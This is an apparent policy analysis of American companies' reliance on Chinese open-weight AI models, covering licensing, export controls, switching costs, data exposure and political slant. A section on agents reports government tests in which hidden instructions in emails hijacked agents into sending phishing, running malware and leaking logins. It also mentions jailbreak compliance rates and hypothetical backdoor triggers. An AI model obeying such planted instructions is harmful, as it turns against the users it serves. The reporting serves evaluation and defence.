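Part of each loss is an accounting charge rather than cash spent, and all three companies have grown a lot since. The two Chinese companies lost more per dollar of revenue, as young companies often do, but OpenAI lost about 15 times as much in six months as they lost together in a year.

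American developers also have far more money to lose. MiniMax raised $619 million when it listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, according to Luong. OpenAI announced a $40 billion funding round in March 2025, about 65 times as much.

State ownership could still make a difference, because a city may put up with losses for longer than a private fund would. That would help Zhipu keep its prices low for years. But Hangzhou and Chengdu want AI companies and jobs in their own cities, which is an obvious reason to invest that doesn't involve American customers.

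### Has the charging begun?

The chairmen also write, in the title of the fourth finding, that "the monetization phase has begun". In the foreword they cite as evidence new licences that require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. They don't name the models there, quote a clause or say how large a user must be for the requirement to apply.

Earlier Chinese licences had similar conditions. When Alibaba released its largest Qwen2.5 model in September 2024, any company with more than 100 million monthly users had to ask for a separate licence. Alibaba dropped that condition for Qwen3 in April 2025 and used Apache 2.0 instead. Under Moonshot's milder licence for Kimi K2 that July, a company with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, had to display the model's name prominently in its product but didn't have to pay.

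If developers are now asking large users to negotiate, Moonshot's term was a step toward that, while Alibaba's earlier change moved away from it. These changes look more like companies testing how much they can ask for than like a phase in a national plan.

The foreword's examples of harder terms don't include a price rise. If a Chinese developer raised its API prices, that would hurt customers who use its API, but it wouldn't directly affect Airbnb or DoorDash, which according to Bot Mutiny had paid no Chinese developer.

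Some developers no longer release everything, which is better evidence of a move toward charging. Alibaba has published most of the Qwen family but kept Qwen3-Max closed and sells access to it through an API. Cheung and Wang cite Chinese press reports of a dispute inside Alibaba in January 2026, in which engineers wanted to publish the weights in full and managers cared more about API revenue. A Taipei Times commentary (2026) on Alibaba's shift explains the managers' side, arguing that publishing a model brings prestige and helps small laboratories win attention but doesn't pay for training and running one.

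The chairmen are right that Chinese developers want to make money from their models, but it is normal for a company's managers to overrule its engineers to earn more from an API.

### Keeping the best models at home

The foreword's other sign of harder terms is that Beijing has "reportedly considered" restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (Potkin, 2026), a Reuters report, cited three people familiar with meetings that the Ministry of Commerce had held over the previous month with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Two of the three said the participants had discussed limits on the most advanced models, both closed and more open ones.

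Officials had not decided whether or when to impose the limits, which might apply only to future models. They also discussed making it an offence under national security law to leak or steal AI technology, and restricting who could fund Chinese AI startups. These proposals seem meant more to protect valuable technology than to pressure foreign customers.

In May, at a legal roundtable convened by China's Supreme People's Court, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three levels of control, which give an idea of what the limits might look like. Developers of basic models would only have to file paperwork. More advanced models would be subject to export controls and a security assessment. Developers would generally not publish the most sensitive models.

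Beijing hadn't stopped major releases by the end of July. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 nine days after the Reuters story and posted the weights on July 27, a day ahead of schedule. Cheung and Wang note that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, was surprised that Beijing still allowed the release of such a capable model.

The chairmen treat new licences and possible export limits as part of the same trend, but the two conflict. Moonshot can't charge an American company for a model that Beijing won't let it export. Export limits would also drive foreign users to other suppliers, which would undermine any effort to make them dependent. The limits make more sense as a security measure, similar to the one Washington took in June when it barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's most advanced models.

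One way to reconcile them is that Beijing could let the companies supply foreigners in normal times and threaten to stop exports in a dispute. It similarly restricted exports of rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics, during the 2025 trade conflict with the United States. It could do that whether or not China had built up its mines and refineries for that purpose. This may be the best argument for the chairmen's concern, because it holds even if nobody in Beijing intended dependence when Alibaba first released Qwen. But a model, unlike a metal, doesn't have to be shipped again each month, so Moonshot could withhold only later versions from DoorDash, which already has the file.

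### Why a company would give its model away

Chinese developers have good commercial reasons to publish their weights. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) starts its account in late 2022, when the United States restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. This left Chinese developers with a much stronger competitor and less access to the chips they needed to catch up.

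DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5 percent of America's computing power. The shortage of chips makes open weights attractive because a developer needs chips to serve customers as well as to train models. If a hundred American companies run Kimi on their own machines, Moonshot gains a hundred prominent users without using any of its own chips to serve them.

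Chinese companies also have to overcome distrust. Li Zixuan, a product director at Zhipu, told the newsletter ChinaTalk that the company kept its best model closed in 2024 but changed its mind after the success of DeepSeek's R1. He said that Zhipu, as a Chinese company, couldn't get into the American market with an API because "people just don't accept your API". American companies may be more willing to use an open Chinese model, since they can run it on servers in the United States without sending their data to China.

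Li also spoke openly about making money, saying that a company has to "expand the cake first" before it takes a bite. The chairmen could fairly quote this to support their claim that free models are a first step toward paid ones. But Li was describing Zhipu's plan to earn a return from its API and partnerships, and software companies all over the world give away a basic product and charge for a better one.

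Wu (2025), deputy director of the Institute of Software at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, makes a similar case in *Thoughts on AI innovation and open source development*. He argues that software's main strength is its users, because more users bring more feedback and improvements, and that clever software can make up for scarce hardware. Much of his article is about China's own dependence on American technology. Chinese developers publish their models on GitHub, which Microsoft owns, and rely on Meta's programming tools and Nvidia's software, and he worries that the Americans could cut them off. He wants China to build alternatives, much as the chairmen want an American substitute for Qwen.

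The Takshashila Institution adds a more aggressive motive, undermining the revenue of closed American developers. It lists this alongside lower training costs, prestige, state-backed finance and a long-term effort to spread Chinese cloud services. This wouldn't require anyone to become dependent on China, because free models could force OpenAI to lower its prices even if every American company could drop Qwen the next day.

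### Data from factories

Luong's paper for the congressional commission gives a different explanation, in which foreign companies matter less. It describes two ways that using open models leads to better ones. First, developers around the world download a Chinese model, adapt it and post their versions, which Chinese laboratories can build on. Second, Chinese factories and warehouses install small models, and their machines produce data that developers can use to improve the next models.

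The factory data could become valuable because AI companies may run out of good text from the internet, and nobody can download data from a production line. According to Luong, AI at one factory in Guangdong used data from high-definition cameras to improve quality inspection. Equipment repair rates fell by 20 percent, and the factory saved more than a million yuan a year, or about $140,000. That is a small sum for one factory, but China has an enormous number of them. It is less certain whether the factories can share their data. Tang Jie, a cofounder of Zhipu, has complained that China's good data is "fragmented and scattered".

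American companies contribute little to either process. No one has shown that Airbnb has given Alibaba the data from its support conversations, and a version of Qwen that Airbnb keeps private can't help other developers. On this account, Beijing supports open models mainly to get them into Chinese industry, and their use in America is mostly a side effect. Chan made a related point to the Select Committee, saying that Chinese policymakers weren't aiming for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at every kind of mental work.

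Luong doesn't claim to know whether China chose openness or was forced into it. The paper calls that "an open question".

### An argument Beijing hasn't settled

Graham Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the Chinese government hasn't decided how to balance openness against control, whereas the chairmen write as if Beijing had one plan. In July, Xi Jinping told an AI conference in Shanghai that countries should "encourage open source and openness", but Webster notes that Xi's next main point was about keeping AI secure and controllable. Some observers concluded from the speech that China had committed itself to open weights, but the phrase about openness goes back to a 2017 plan, from before modern language models existed.

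Webster says Beijing could stop these releases, so it presumably didn't see DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. He thinks a growing threat of cyberattacks on China could change its mind, but doubts that political dissent would, because the government already watches Chinese internet users closely and developers train some political discipline into the models. *China weighs open-weight AI’s security risks against national tech innovation strategy* (Shen, 2026) quotes Mark Witzke, a researcher who likewise expects that China may come to find its best models too dangerous to publish.

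Cheung and Wang see the policy as more deliberate and call it "a calculated strategy", but their reasons are mostly about China's own needs. Open weights let Chinese chipmakers adapt their products to popular models, and let the government and banks run AI offline without a foreign supplier that could cut them off. Influence in developing countries is a further benefit. Cheung and Wang also say Chinese companies would have reasons to publish their weights without any push from Beijing.

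The newsletter China Policy argues that Beijing's current approach is contradictory. Open source works because many people in many countries can contribute with little supervision, but Beijing is building a system to supervise it.

### Telling the explanations apart

Many of the facts the chairmen cite fit every explanation. A company would set low prices whether it wanted to win customers, serve Beijing or hurt OpenAI, and in each case it would eventually charge for its best work. State funding shows that officials want the industry to grow, but it doesn't show what they want from foreigners.

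The differences in which models Chinese companies release are strong evidence against the claim that they release models mainly to carry out a state plan to make foreigners dependent on them. ByteDance, one of China's biggest technology companies, keeps its Doubao models closed. Alibaba has held back Qwen3-Max, and Zhipu published its best model only after DeepSeek's success. These choices would be hard to explain if Beijing were directing companies to release models for that purpose.

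The timing also fits a commercial explanation better, though not perfectly. Luong cites data from the research group Epoch AI in which Chinese open models already outnumbered closed ones in 2023, two years before the State Council document that the chairmen apparently quote. But the 2017 plan had already encouraged open-source platforms, so the companies knew that officials would approve.

It is harder to judge whether the state itself wants dependence. The state probably wants some countries to rely on Chinese standards and cloud services, given what people like Zhang write and what Shanghai is paying for. There is much less evidence that it set out to make American companies dependent. A funding contract that required a developer to publish its weights, or an official target for adoption in the United States, would strengthen that case, and the classified annex may contain something of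 the kind. As for the published evidence, it would be most useful for the chairmen to identify the original text behind the "high-stickiness" phrase, so that readers could see whether the researchers wrote about dependence at all.

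## How hard it would be to stop using a Chinese model

An American company depends on a Chinese model only if it would have trouble replacing it. The chairmen give two different impressions of how hard that would be. In their foreword, as posted by the House Committee on Homeland Security, they write that replacing models derived from Chinese ones "can take months of work". But they also compare the models to Huawei's equipment, and Smalley summarizes the report as warning that removal would take several years and cost taxpayers billions once the models become entrenched. Several years of work at public expense would be a national problem rather than a nuisance that a company could handle with a few months of its own engineering time.

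### What a replacement involves

If Airbnb had to replace the version of Qwen behind its support assistant, it could find candidates within days. Its engineers could download an open-weight model or open an account with the developer of a closed one. They would have fewer good options if they insisted on downloadable weights. The Manhattan Institute calls Chinese laboratories "the global default" for these.

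Airbnb would then have to repeat the fine-tuning, because the changes it made to Qwen's weights would mean nothing in another model. This is cheaper than it sounds. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each token. For a model with 30 billion weights and 100,000 saved conversations of 2,000 tokens each, one pass through the data would take:

6 × 30 billion × 200 million = 3.6 × 10¹⁹ operations

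A modern AI chip can do about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so this is about 25 hours of chip time, or $50 at the $2 an hour assumed earlier. A hundred attempts would cost $5,000. The expensive part was collecting and cleaning the conversations, but Airbnb could reuse them if it had kept them.

Switching would be harder for Anysphere, because the further training is a large part of what makes Composer 2 its own product. The company would have to redo any reinforcement learning on the new base model.

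The next step is rewriting the instructions that tell the model how to behave, such as when to offer a refund. Wording that engineers refined for Qwen may make another model give overly long answers or offer too many refunds. One set of instructions might take an afternoon to fix, but a company with hundreds of sets would need weeks.

Testing is usually slower. Suppose the old model fails on 15 percent of hard questions and the new one on 17 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual standard of statistical significance, Airbnb would need about 5,300 answers from each model. Its guests would soon ask enough questions, but someone would have to judge the answers. At five minutes per answer, this would take five people more than four weeks, or about 880 hours in total.

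Finding rare mistakes takes even larger tests. If a model gave a guest someone else's door code once in 10,000 exchanges, testers would have to run about 30,000 exchanges to be 95 percent sure of seeing it. At 80,000 exchanges a day, this would happen to Airbnb guests about eight times a day.

Finally, engineers have to change the systems around the model. Sometimes this means editing one line of code, because many hosts accept requests in the same format. It takes much longer if other programs depend on the layout of the model's answers, or if the answers feed into further automated steps. A small change in wording can then cause an error several steps later, so the company has to test the whole chain again.

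### Six months for one model

DoorDash told the committees that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch models almost immediately for most of its other uses. IANS opened its story with the six-month estimate and didn't mention the other until the fifth paragraph. Bot Mutiny attributes both estimates to DoorDash's written response and briefing, so they are the company's judgment, not measurements.

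DoorDash had reasons both to understate and to overstate how hard it would be to replace a Chinese model. A company that lawmakers accuse of depending on China wants to look able to switch, but if it fears a ban, it also wants switching to look expensive. DoorDash's mixed answer is still believable, because a model that does one separate job is easy to replace, unlike one that other systems rely on.

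DoorDash had also shown that it could change models. It had compared its old code-review system with the Kimi and Fable pairing on its own coding benchmark, DashBench, before switching. It could use the same benchmark to choose an American replacement for Kimi. A company without such a benchmark would have to build one first.

Six months could still be too long if a company had to stop using a model at short notice. In their July letter, posted by the House Committee on Homeland Security, the chairmen asked DoorDash for any plans to suspend or replace its Chinese models if new intelligence or legal restrictions made them unacceptable. The legal position can change quickly. On June 8 the Pentagon listed Alibaba, an investor in Moonshot, as a Chinese military company, although the listing doesn't stop private companies from using either company's models. If the Treasury sanctioned Moonshot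 and gave users 30 days to stop, a company that needed six months to replace its model would have a serious problem, whereas a year's notice would make the replacement routine engineering.

Using a worse substitute could easily cost more than switching to it. A switch that took five engineers six months would cost $750,000, assuming each engineer costs $300,000 a year. In the earlier example of 80,000 hard questions a day, a model that failed on two more questions in every hundred cost an extra $8,000 a day, which would exceed $750,000 after about three months. For a company in that position, the shortage of good American open-weight models matters more than the work of moving to one.

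### A copy that the developer can't take back

Developers lose control of weights once they publish them, as Khawam notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026), and that loss of control also protects the user. Neither Moonshot nor Beijing can switch off DoorDash's copy of Kimi or raise its price.

Brookings notes that providers of closed models keep that control. When a provider retires an old version, its customers have to rewrite instructions and repeat tests on the provider's schedule. In this respect Airbnb is more exposed to its American suppliers of closed models than to Alibaba. The chairmen came close to conceding this when they wrote in the July letter that open weights may reduce "vendor dependency risks".

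But the copy doesn't improve. It knows nothing about events after its training, nobody has promised to fix its flaws, and rival models keep getting better. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a rough measure of how fast. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and supports open-source software, used data from the evaluator METR on the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For closed models, that length was doubling about every 5.5 months. If a company downloaded a model that matched the best closed one and then never updated it, the best closed models would soon be able to do longer tasks by these factors:

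- After six months: 2^(6/5.5) = 2.1 times as long
- After a year: 2^(12/5.5) = 4.5 times as long

An old copy of Qwen could be good enough for Airbnb for a long time, because summarizing a support call would take a person a few minutes and the job won't get much longer next year. Anysphere sells a coding tool to programmers who can compare it with its rivals every day, so it could start losing customers within months if it kept using an old version of Kimi.

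Even a company that needs new versions isn't necessarily locked in. Airbnb has to fine-tune again, check its instructions and repeat its tests each time it moves to a new version of Qwen, and moving to an American model involves mostly the same work. Staying with Qwen saves some of that work, since the engineers know the model's quirks and the lawyers have read similar licences. But if another developer offers a comparable model, a company that is due to upgrade can switch to it with little extra work.

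### What could interrupt the next version

Chinese developers could keep more of their best models closed, and the Chinese government has considered export limits. In November 2026, however, the US government was the more immediate threat to American companies' access to new versions.

Chinese companies that couldn't import advanced American chips could still rent them in data centers abroad. On November 15 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, or BIS (2026), announced a rule to prevent this. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule took effect on November 19 and requires a licence for chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with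 an exception for qualifying American companies.

A week later, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Moonshot thought losing overseas computing entirely could stretch the time between its major releases from the usual six months to a year or longer. Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but hadn't. One of the people said American defenses against distillation were partly to blame, and that the chip rule could delay the model until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

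That is early evidence that Chinese developers rely on distillation to some extent. But it comes from one anonymous person, and a company running late may prefer to blame American defenses rather than its own mistakes.

The restrictions haven't stopped releases altogether. On November 23 Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion weights. Z.AI says a new design lets it match models three or four times that size. If that's true, the shortage of chips may be pushing Chinese developers toward models that are also cheaper for American companies to run.

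Chip controls don't affect the copies of Chinese models that American companies already have. If the controls slow the next versions enough, companies that need better models will choose other suppliers when they upgrade. Dependence on China would then shrink without anyone ordering companies to remove Chinese models. But if American developers didn't offer good open-weight models by then, those companies would have to pay more for closed ones or keep using what they had.

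### The comparison with Huawei, ZTE and DJI

The chairmen begin their foreword with the history of Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese makers of telecom equipment. The House Intelligence Committee started investigating them in November 2011 and published its report in October 2012. According to The IT Law Wiki, the report advised American companies to find another vendor and to consider the long-term security risks. The chairmen write that carriers, mostly small and rural, kept buying the equipment because it was affordable and worked.

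The chairmen's figure of $5 billion for removing it is accurate for the whole program, which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) runs. The FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026) puts the approved cost estimates at $4.98 billion. Congress provided $1.9 billion in 2020 and in December 2024 let the FCC borrow the other $3.08 billion. By May 29, 2026, the FCC had approved claims for only $1.49 billion, or 30 percent of the total.

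Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury after Spectrum Auction* (2026) reports that the FCC has repaid the loan with money from a sale of radio frequencies. The public still bears the cost, because the government could have spent that money on something else.

Removal has been slow. By mid-June 2026, more than 13 years after the warning, carriers had finished 53 of the 126 projects, or 42 percent. The headline of Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026) slightly overstates this. But much of the delay was due to a lack of funding. The first round covered only about 39.5 percent of approved costs. The FCC began distributing the rest in May 2025 and gave carriers a year to finish. The number of completed projects then rose from 13 in its December 2025 report to 53 in June.

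Most of the other delays were physical. In the latest updates to the FCC, about 35 percent of recipients reported trouble getting replacement equipment, 15 percent labor shortages, 15 percent bad weather, and 11 percent problems with permits or site access. Airbnb would not face physical delays such as bad weather in replacing Qwen, because Qwen is software.

The chairmen's second example is DJI, the Chinese drone maker. They say its cheap drones were in common use at police departments, farms and power companies by December 2025, when the federal government restricted new foreign-made models and components. They cite no removal program or cost for DJI, and the restriction let owners keep flying the drones they had. The example supports their account of how a cheap product spreads, but not their claim that removing it takes years and costs billions. A similar rule for AI would block new Chinese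 models but let DoorDash keep using its copy of Kimi.

| | Huawei and ZTE equipment | DJI drones | Downloaded Chinese model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why buyers chose it | Cheap and good enough | Cheap and good enough | Cheap, adaptable and good enough |
| Work needed to replace it | New equipment, crews and permits | New drones and some retraining | Fine-tuning, new instructions and tests |
| If the maker stops supplying | No patches or spare parts | No updates or spare parts | No new versions, but the copy still runs |
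| Who pays for removal | Largely the federal government | Usually the owner | The company, unless Congress steps in |
| How to find it | Invoices and inspections | Looking at the drone | Technical records, if anyone kept them |

The comparison is most accurate about how the products spread. Each buyer saves money, while other people bear some of the security risk. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research group, told Smalley that companies and utilities will always ignore security "in pursuit of a lower front end cost".

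The comparison with telecom equipment works much less well for removal. A rural carrier has to keep its customers' phones working while crews change the equipment, whereas Airbnb can run two models side by side, send 1 percent of its chats to the new one, and switch back if something goes wrong. Congress also paid for the telecom work because small carriers couldn't afford it, but DoorDash could pay its own engineers to make the switch.

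The chairmen are worried about what happens once far more companies have adopted the models. According to IANS, they wrote that the country shouldn't "wait five years" and then face "another costly rip and replace effort". Wider use would raise the total cost, but it wouldn't raise the time needed by nearly as much, because a thousand companies could all replace their models in the same six months if there were enough engineers and a good enough substitute.

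### Finding the model first

The chairmen say it is far harder to trace versions of a model that companies have renamed and put into other products than to locate equipment such as "a radio on a cell tower". This is their reply to the argument that software is easier to replace than hardware.

The FCC's reviewers can check a carrier's claims against its invoices, and inspectors can visit the site. In May 2026 the FCC proposed a $14,000 penalty for a recipient that had refused inspectors access. But a free download of a model leaves no invoice, and even a company that deletes the model can't easily prove that no other copy exists.

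In the July letter the chairmen asked DoorDash for each model's "cryptographic hash", a short code calculated from a file and used to identify exact copies of it. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so a fine-tuned version of Qwen won't have the same hash as the original. Someone who has both files can compare the weights instead, since light fine-tuning often leaves them close to the base model's. A customer who only sends questions to a supplier's server can't make that comparison, which is why the chairmen want an AI bill of materials.

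Finding the models was manageable for the companies in the inquiry. DoorDash produced its count of model families less than four months after the chairmen's letter. A bank that buys software from a hundred suppliers would find it harder, and could spend longer finding a Chinese model than replacing it.

Once someone finds the Chinese model, a company can sometimes replace it for all its customers at once. If Anysphere moved Composer 2 to an American base model, programmers who use it through Cursor wouldn't have to fine-tune it themselves. Renamed models installed on customers' own machines are harder to deal with, since each copy has to be replaced separately. The hardest case is probably a model inside a product whose maker has gone out of business, because the customer may have nobody to ask about the base model and no tests for a replacement.

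## Whether the models behave differently inside a company's systems

Replacing a Chinese model is worth the cost only if keeping it would cause harm that another model wouldn't. In their fifth finding, the House Homeland Security and China Select Committees warn of differences that ordinary tests may miss. This could refer to several problems: the company's data could reach China, the model could slant its answers toward Beijing or write insecure code, or someone could have trained it to misbehave when its input contains a secret signal. Researchers have measured the slant toward Beijing many times, but nobody has publicly shown such a signal in a released Chinese model.

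### Where the messages go

In their April letter to Airbnb, the House Homeland Security and China Select Committees argued that a single prompt may reveal little, but many together can expose a company's secrets and its users' data. They pointed to China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, under which companies must "support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work." A Chinese developer that held an American company's messages would find it very hard to refuse a government demand for them. Whether the developer holds those messages depends on how the American company runs the model.

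| How the company uses the model | Who receives its messages | Could Chinese law reach them? |
|---|---|---|
| The Chinese developer's app or API | The developer | Yes |
| A Chinese-owned cloud provider's servers in the United States | The cloud provider | Possibly, through the parent company |
| An American cloud provider's servers | The cloud provider | Not through the model's developer |
| Its own machines | Nobody else | No |

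The letter raises this risk only for APIs, and by November the committees had accepted that American hosting greatly reduces it. Based on Bot Mutiny's account, Airbnb's versions of Qwen belong in the third row.

The best-known evidence of data going to China concerns the first row. CyberScoop's *House investigation into DeepSeek teases out funding, security realities* reports that DeepSeek's service collects users' chat history, device details and typing rhythm, and sends them through infrastructure linked to China Mobile, a state telecom company, but the Select Committee wrote in April 2025 that "the extent of data transmission remains unconfirmed." None of this happens when a company runs downloaded DeepSeek weights without the app.

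Cursor handles more sensitive material than a support chat. The Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026) quotes the chairmen's warning to Anysphere that Cursor may take in the surrounding project files as well as the code a programmer is writing. Those files could include the rules for who can log in, or a fix for a flaw the company hasn't yet repaired. Whether any of this could reach China depends on who runs Composer 2 and where.

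Weights can't open a network connection by themselves, but the software around them can. Some models come with code that the host has to run, and files in some older formats can run code as soon as a program loads them. A careful company uses a format that holds only numbers and blocks the machine's outgoing connections.

### When the model can act

Blocking connections is harder if the model works as an agent that can send emails, open files or run commands. An attacker can hide an instruction in an email, and the agent may obey it as though its user had written it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, now called CAISSI) at the National Institute of Standards and Technology tested this kind of hijacking in September 2025. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow the planted instructions as agents built on American frontier models. In the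 simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' login details.

A newer Chinese model did much better. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), testers picked the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks for each scenario, and none hijacked the model. They then used software to search for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to resist these longer than other open-weight models did, but not as long as closed American models. CAISI tested the American models with their developers' extra safeguards switched on but ran GLM-5.2 from its weights, so part of the remaining gap may come from filters that a host could add.

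Hijacking can send data out of an American server, but the data goes to whoever wrote the email, who could be a criminal in any country. The chairmen's other safety statistic also describes a weakness that anyone could exploit. Under a common jailbreak, which is a prompt worded to get around a model's refusals, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. A jailbreak might let a guest make Airbnb's assistant write something vile, but it wouldn't let the guest see records that the assistant can't open.

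### Federal tests of political slant

China's 2023 rules for generative AI services require content to reflect "socialist core values." The Select Committee concluded in its April 2025 report that state-backed models "covertly censor and manipulate information pursuant to Chinese law." The chairmen repeated this to Airbnb a year later without saying how often it happens. CAISI staff asked models about sensitive subjects and measured how far the answers agreed with the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. The DeepSeek rates below come from TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, and the Kimi rates come from CAISI's own page.

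| Model | Results published | In English | In Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | September 2025 | 5% | 12% |
| American models in the same test | September 2025 | 2–3% | 2–3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | 7% | about 26% |

CAISI enlarged its set of questions before it tested Kimi, so the Kimi and DeepSeek figures aren't comparable. Kimi showed very little slant in Spanish and Arabic.

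CAISI belongs to an administration that wants American AI to win. When it published the DeepSeek results, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said they showed why relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". But CAISI has also published results that don't suit that message. It found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper to use than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks (CAISI, 2026).

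Neither that evaluation nor the GLM-5.2 assessment tested for political slant, so the federal figures on slant describe models from 2025. DoorDash's founder was already writing about Kimi K2.6 in July 2026.

### Why other tests give much higher numbers

In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), human reviewers read four models' Chinese-language answers to 32 sensitive prompts. They found propaganda framing in 94 percent of Qwen's answers and 78 percent of DeepSeek's. In *Chinese AI Models Register a 60 Percent Fail Rate in NewsGuard Audit*, Lin and Sadeghi (2025) tested five Chinese chatbots on false claims that Beijing promotes. The chatbots failed to give accurate information 60 percent of the time across English and Mandarin.

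These tests measure different things. An answer about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown that agrees with one of ten Party talking points would score 10 percent by CAISI's method for Kimi, but a reviewer could reasonably class the whole answer as propaganda. Asking about claims known to be false is also a harsher test than asking neutral questions.

Small tests can also mislead. *Detection Is Cheap* first screened 46 models with only eight prompts, and eight of the models seemed to censor Western subjects more than Chinese ones. The pattern disappeared with 32 prompts.

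Counting refusals misses part of the slant, because a model can also change the subject or give only some of the help requested. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026), such responses made up 23 percent of political answers in Chinese and 2 percent of those in English. Newer models don't necessarily answer more completely. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) found that DeepSeek's V3 gave complete answers to 52 percent of sensitive questions in Chinese, compared with 30 percent for R1, released a month later.

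The slant also affects questions about other countries. According to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, Kimi switched to Party messaging in about a third of its answers on politically sensitive topics, and DeepSeek in about a quarter, whichever country the question was about. A user who asked about an ethnic minority in another country could get China's official position instead.

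### The app, the weights and the host

Tests have produced conflicting results on whether English-speaking users avoid most of the slant. CAISI's results suggest that they do. In *Detection Is Cheap*, Zhipu's GLM-Z1 answered all 32 prompts accurately in English, but in Chinese it refused to discuss Tiananmen, censorship or Hong Kong. Yet *Controlling information in the age of AI*, which tested three Chinese chatbots with more than 100 prompts, found nearly the same results in English, French and Japanese as in Mandarin.

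The most likely explanation is that a chatbot's operator can filter questions and answers in any language with software separate from the model. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested 19 models on 50 factual claims critical of China, such as that the army violently suppressed the Tiananmen protests. It found evidence of blocking by the provider rather than refusal by the model. An American company that runs only the model's weights does not get those filters.

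Some of a model's behavior remains when a company runs it on its own systems. The security company CrowdStrike ran DeepSeek-R1's weights directly and asked for code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. R1 refused 45 percent of the time. In some of those cases, it planned the code in detail in its visible reasoning, then gave a one-line refusal. No outside filter was running, so this behavior must have come from the weights.

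Hosting can still affect a model's answers. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared R1 with a group of mostly Western models on 100 questions about China-sensitive topics. R1's answers differed clearly from the other models', but the answers from a copy of R1 hosted on Amazon's cloud did not. Amazon's settings may explain this, though that is a guess. A company would do better to test the copy it runs than to rely on someone else's result for a model of the same name.

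### American models lean too

Some of the slant in Chinese-language answers probably comes from the Chinese text that every developer trains on. *'Multi-part case study on China's media'* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a study in *Nature* in which researchers asked American models the same political questions in Chinese and English. The Chinese answer was more favorable to China's leaders and institutions 88.2 percent of the time for Claude Opus and 84 percent for GPT-4o. These percentages measure how often the Chinese answer was more favorable, not by how much, so they are compatible with the low scores CAISI gave American models.

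Choosing an American model reduces the slant but doesn't remove it, because American models can also apply other governments' restrictions. Osmonbekov reports that Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, tested ten models, most of them American. On average, they refused 34 percent of requests to write political criticism about countries with restrictive speech laws, and 14 percent of those about countries with freer speech. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping but wrote all five about Donald Trump.

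### Can a company train the slant out?

The evidence on retraining looks contradictory. In *Guided Intelligence*, Colville, Yang and colleagues tested models from ten companies, including new models built on Chinese ones, and found none completely free of Beijing's "information guidance". Developers struggled to remove it. Even after they had stripped out a model's refusals, its answers still presented subjects the way the Party prefers. The study is qualitative, and its funder, the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency, works against foreign influence operations.

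A test by the American company CTGT had the opposite result. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that CTGT trained a model on the answers of DeepSeek V4 Flash and compared the two on 152 pairs of prompts. The DeepSeek model answered that there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps, while the new model answered that evidence showed the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". CTGT tested only one pair of models and doesn't know why the censorship didn't carry over. It also sells customized models, although it says those don't use Chinese ones.

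The two findings conflict less than they seem to. CTGT's model had learned only from DeepSeek's answers, while Colville and colleagues mostly considered developers who kept a Chinese model's weights and trained them further. Airbnb's version of Qwen was made the second way.

Fine-tuning can change a model's answers on political topics if the training examples are political. In the *Nature* study, researchers trained an older Meta model on 6,400 news items scripted by the Chinese state. The retrained model gave a more Beijing-friendly answer than the original nearly 80 percent of the time. A company could presumably push Qwen in the other direction with a few thousand well-chosen examples. But Airbnb's support conversations are about refunds and door codes, so training on them would probably do little to change Qwen's answers about Taiwan.

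For the same reason, the slant rarely matters in customer support. Suppose that one in every 10,000 of Airbnb's exchanges touches on a subject Beijing considers sensitive, and that the model slants a quarter of its answers to those:

80,000 × 1/10,000 × 25% = 2 slanted answers a day

Two a day could still embarrass Airbnb, for example if its assistant told a host in Taipei that Taiwan was part of China. The company could prevent most of them by telling the assistant to avoid politics and checking its Chinese replies more closely. Problems in summaries are a little harder to prevent, because a guest's complaint might mention a protest that the summary then leaves out.

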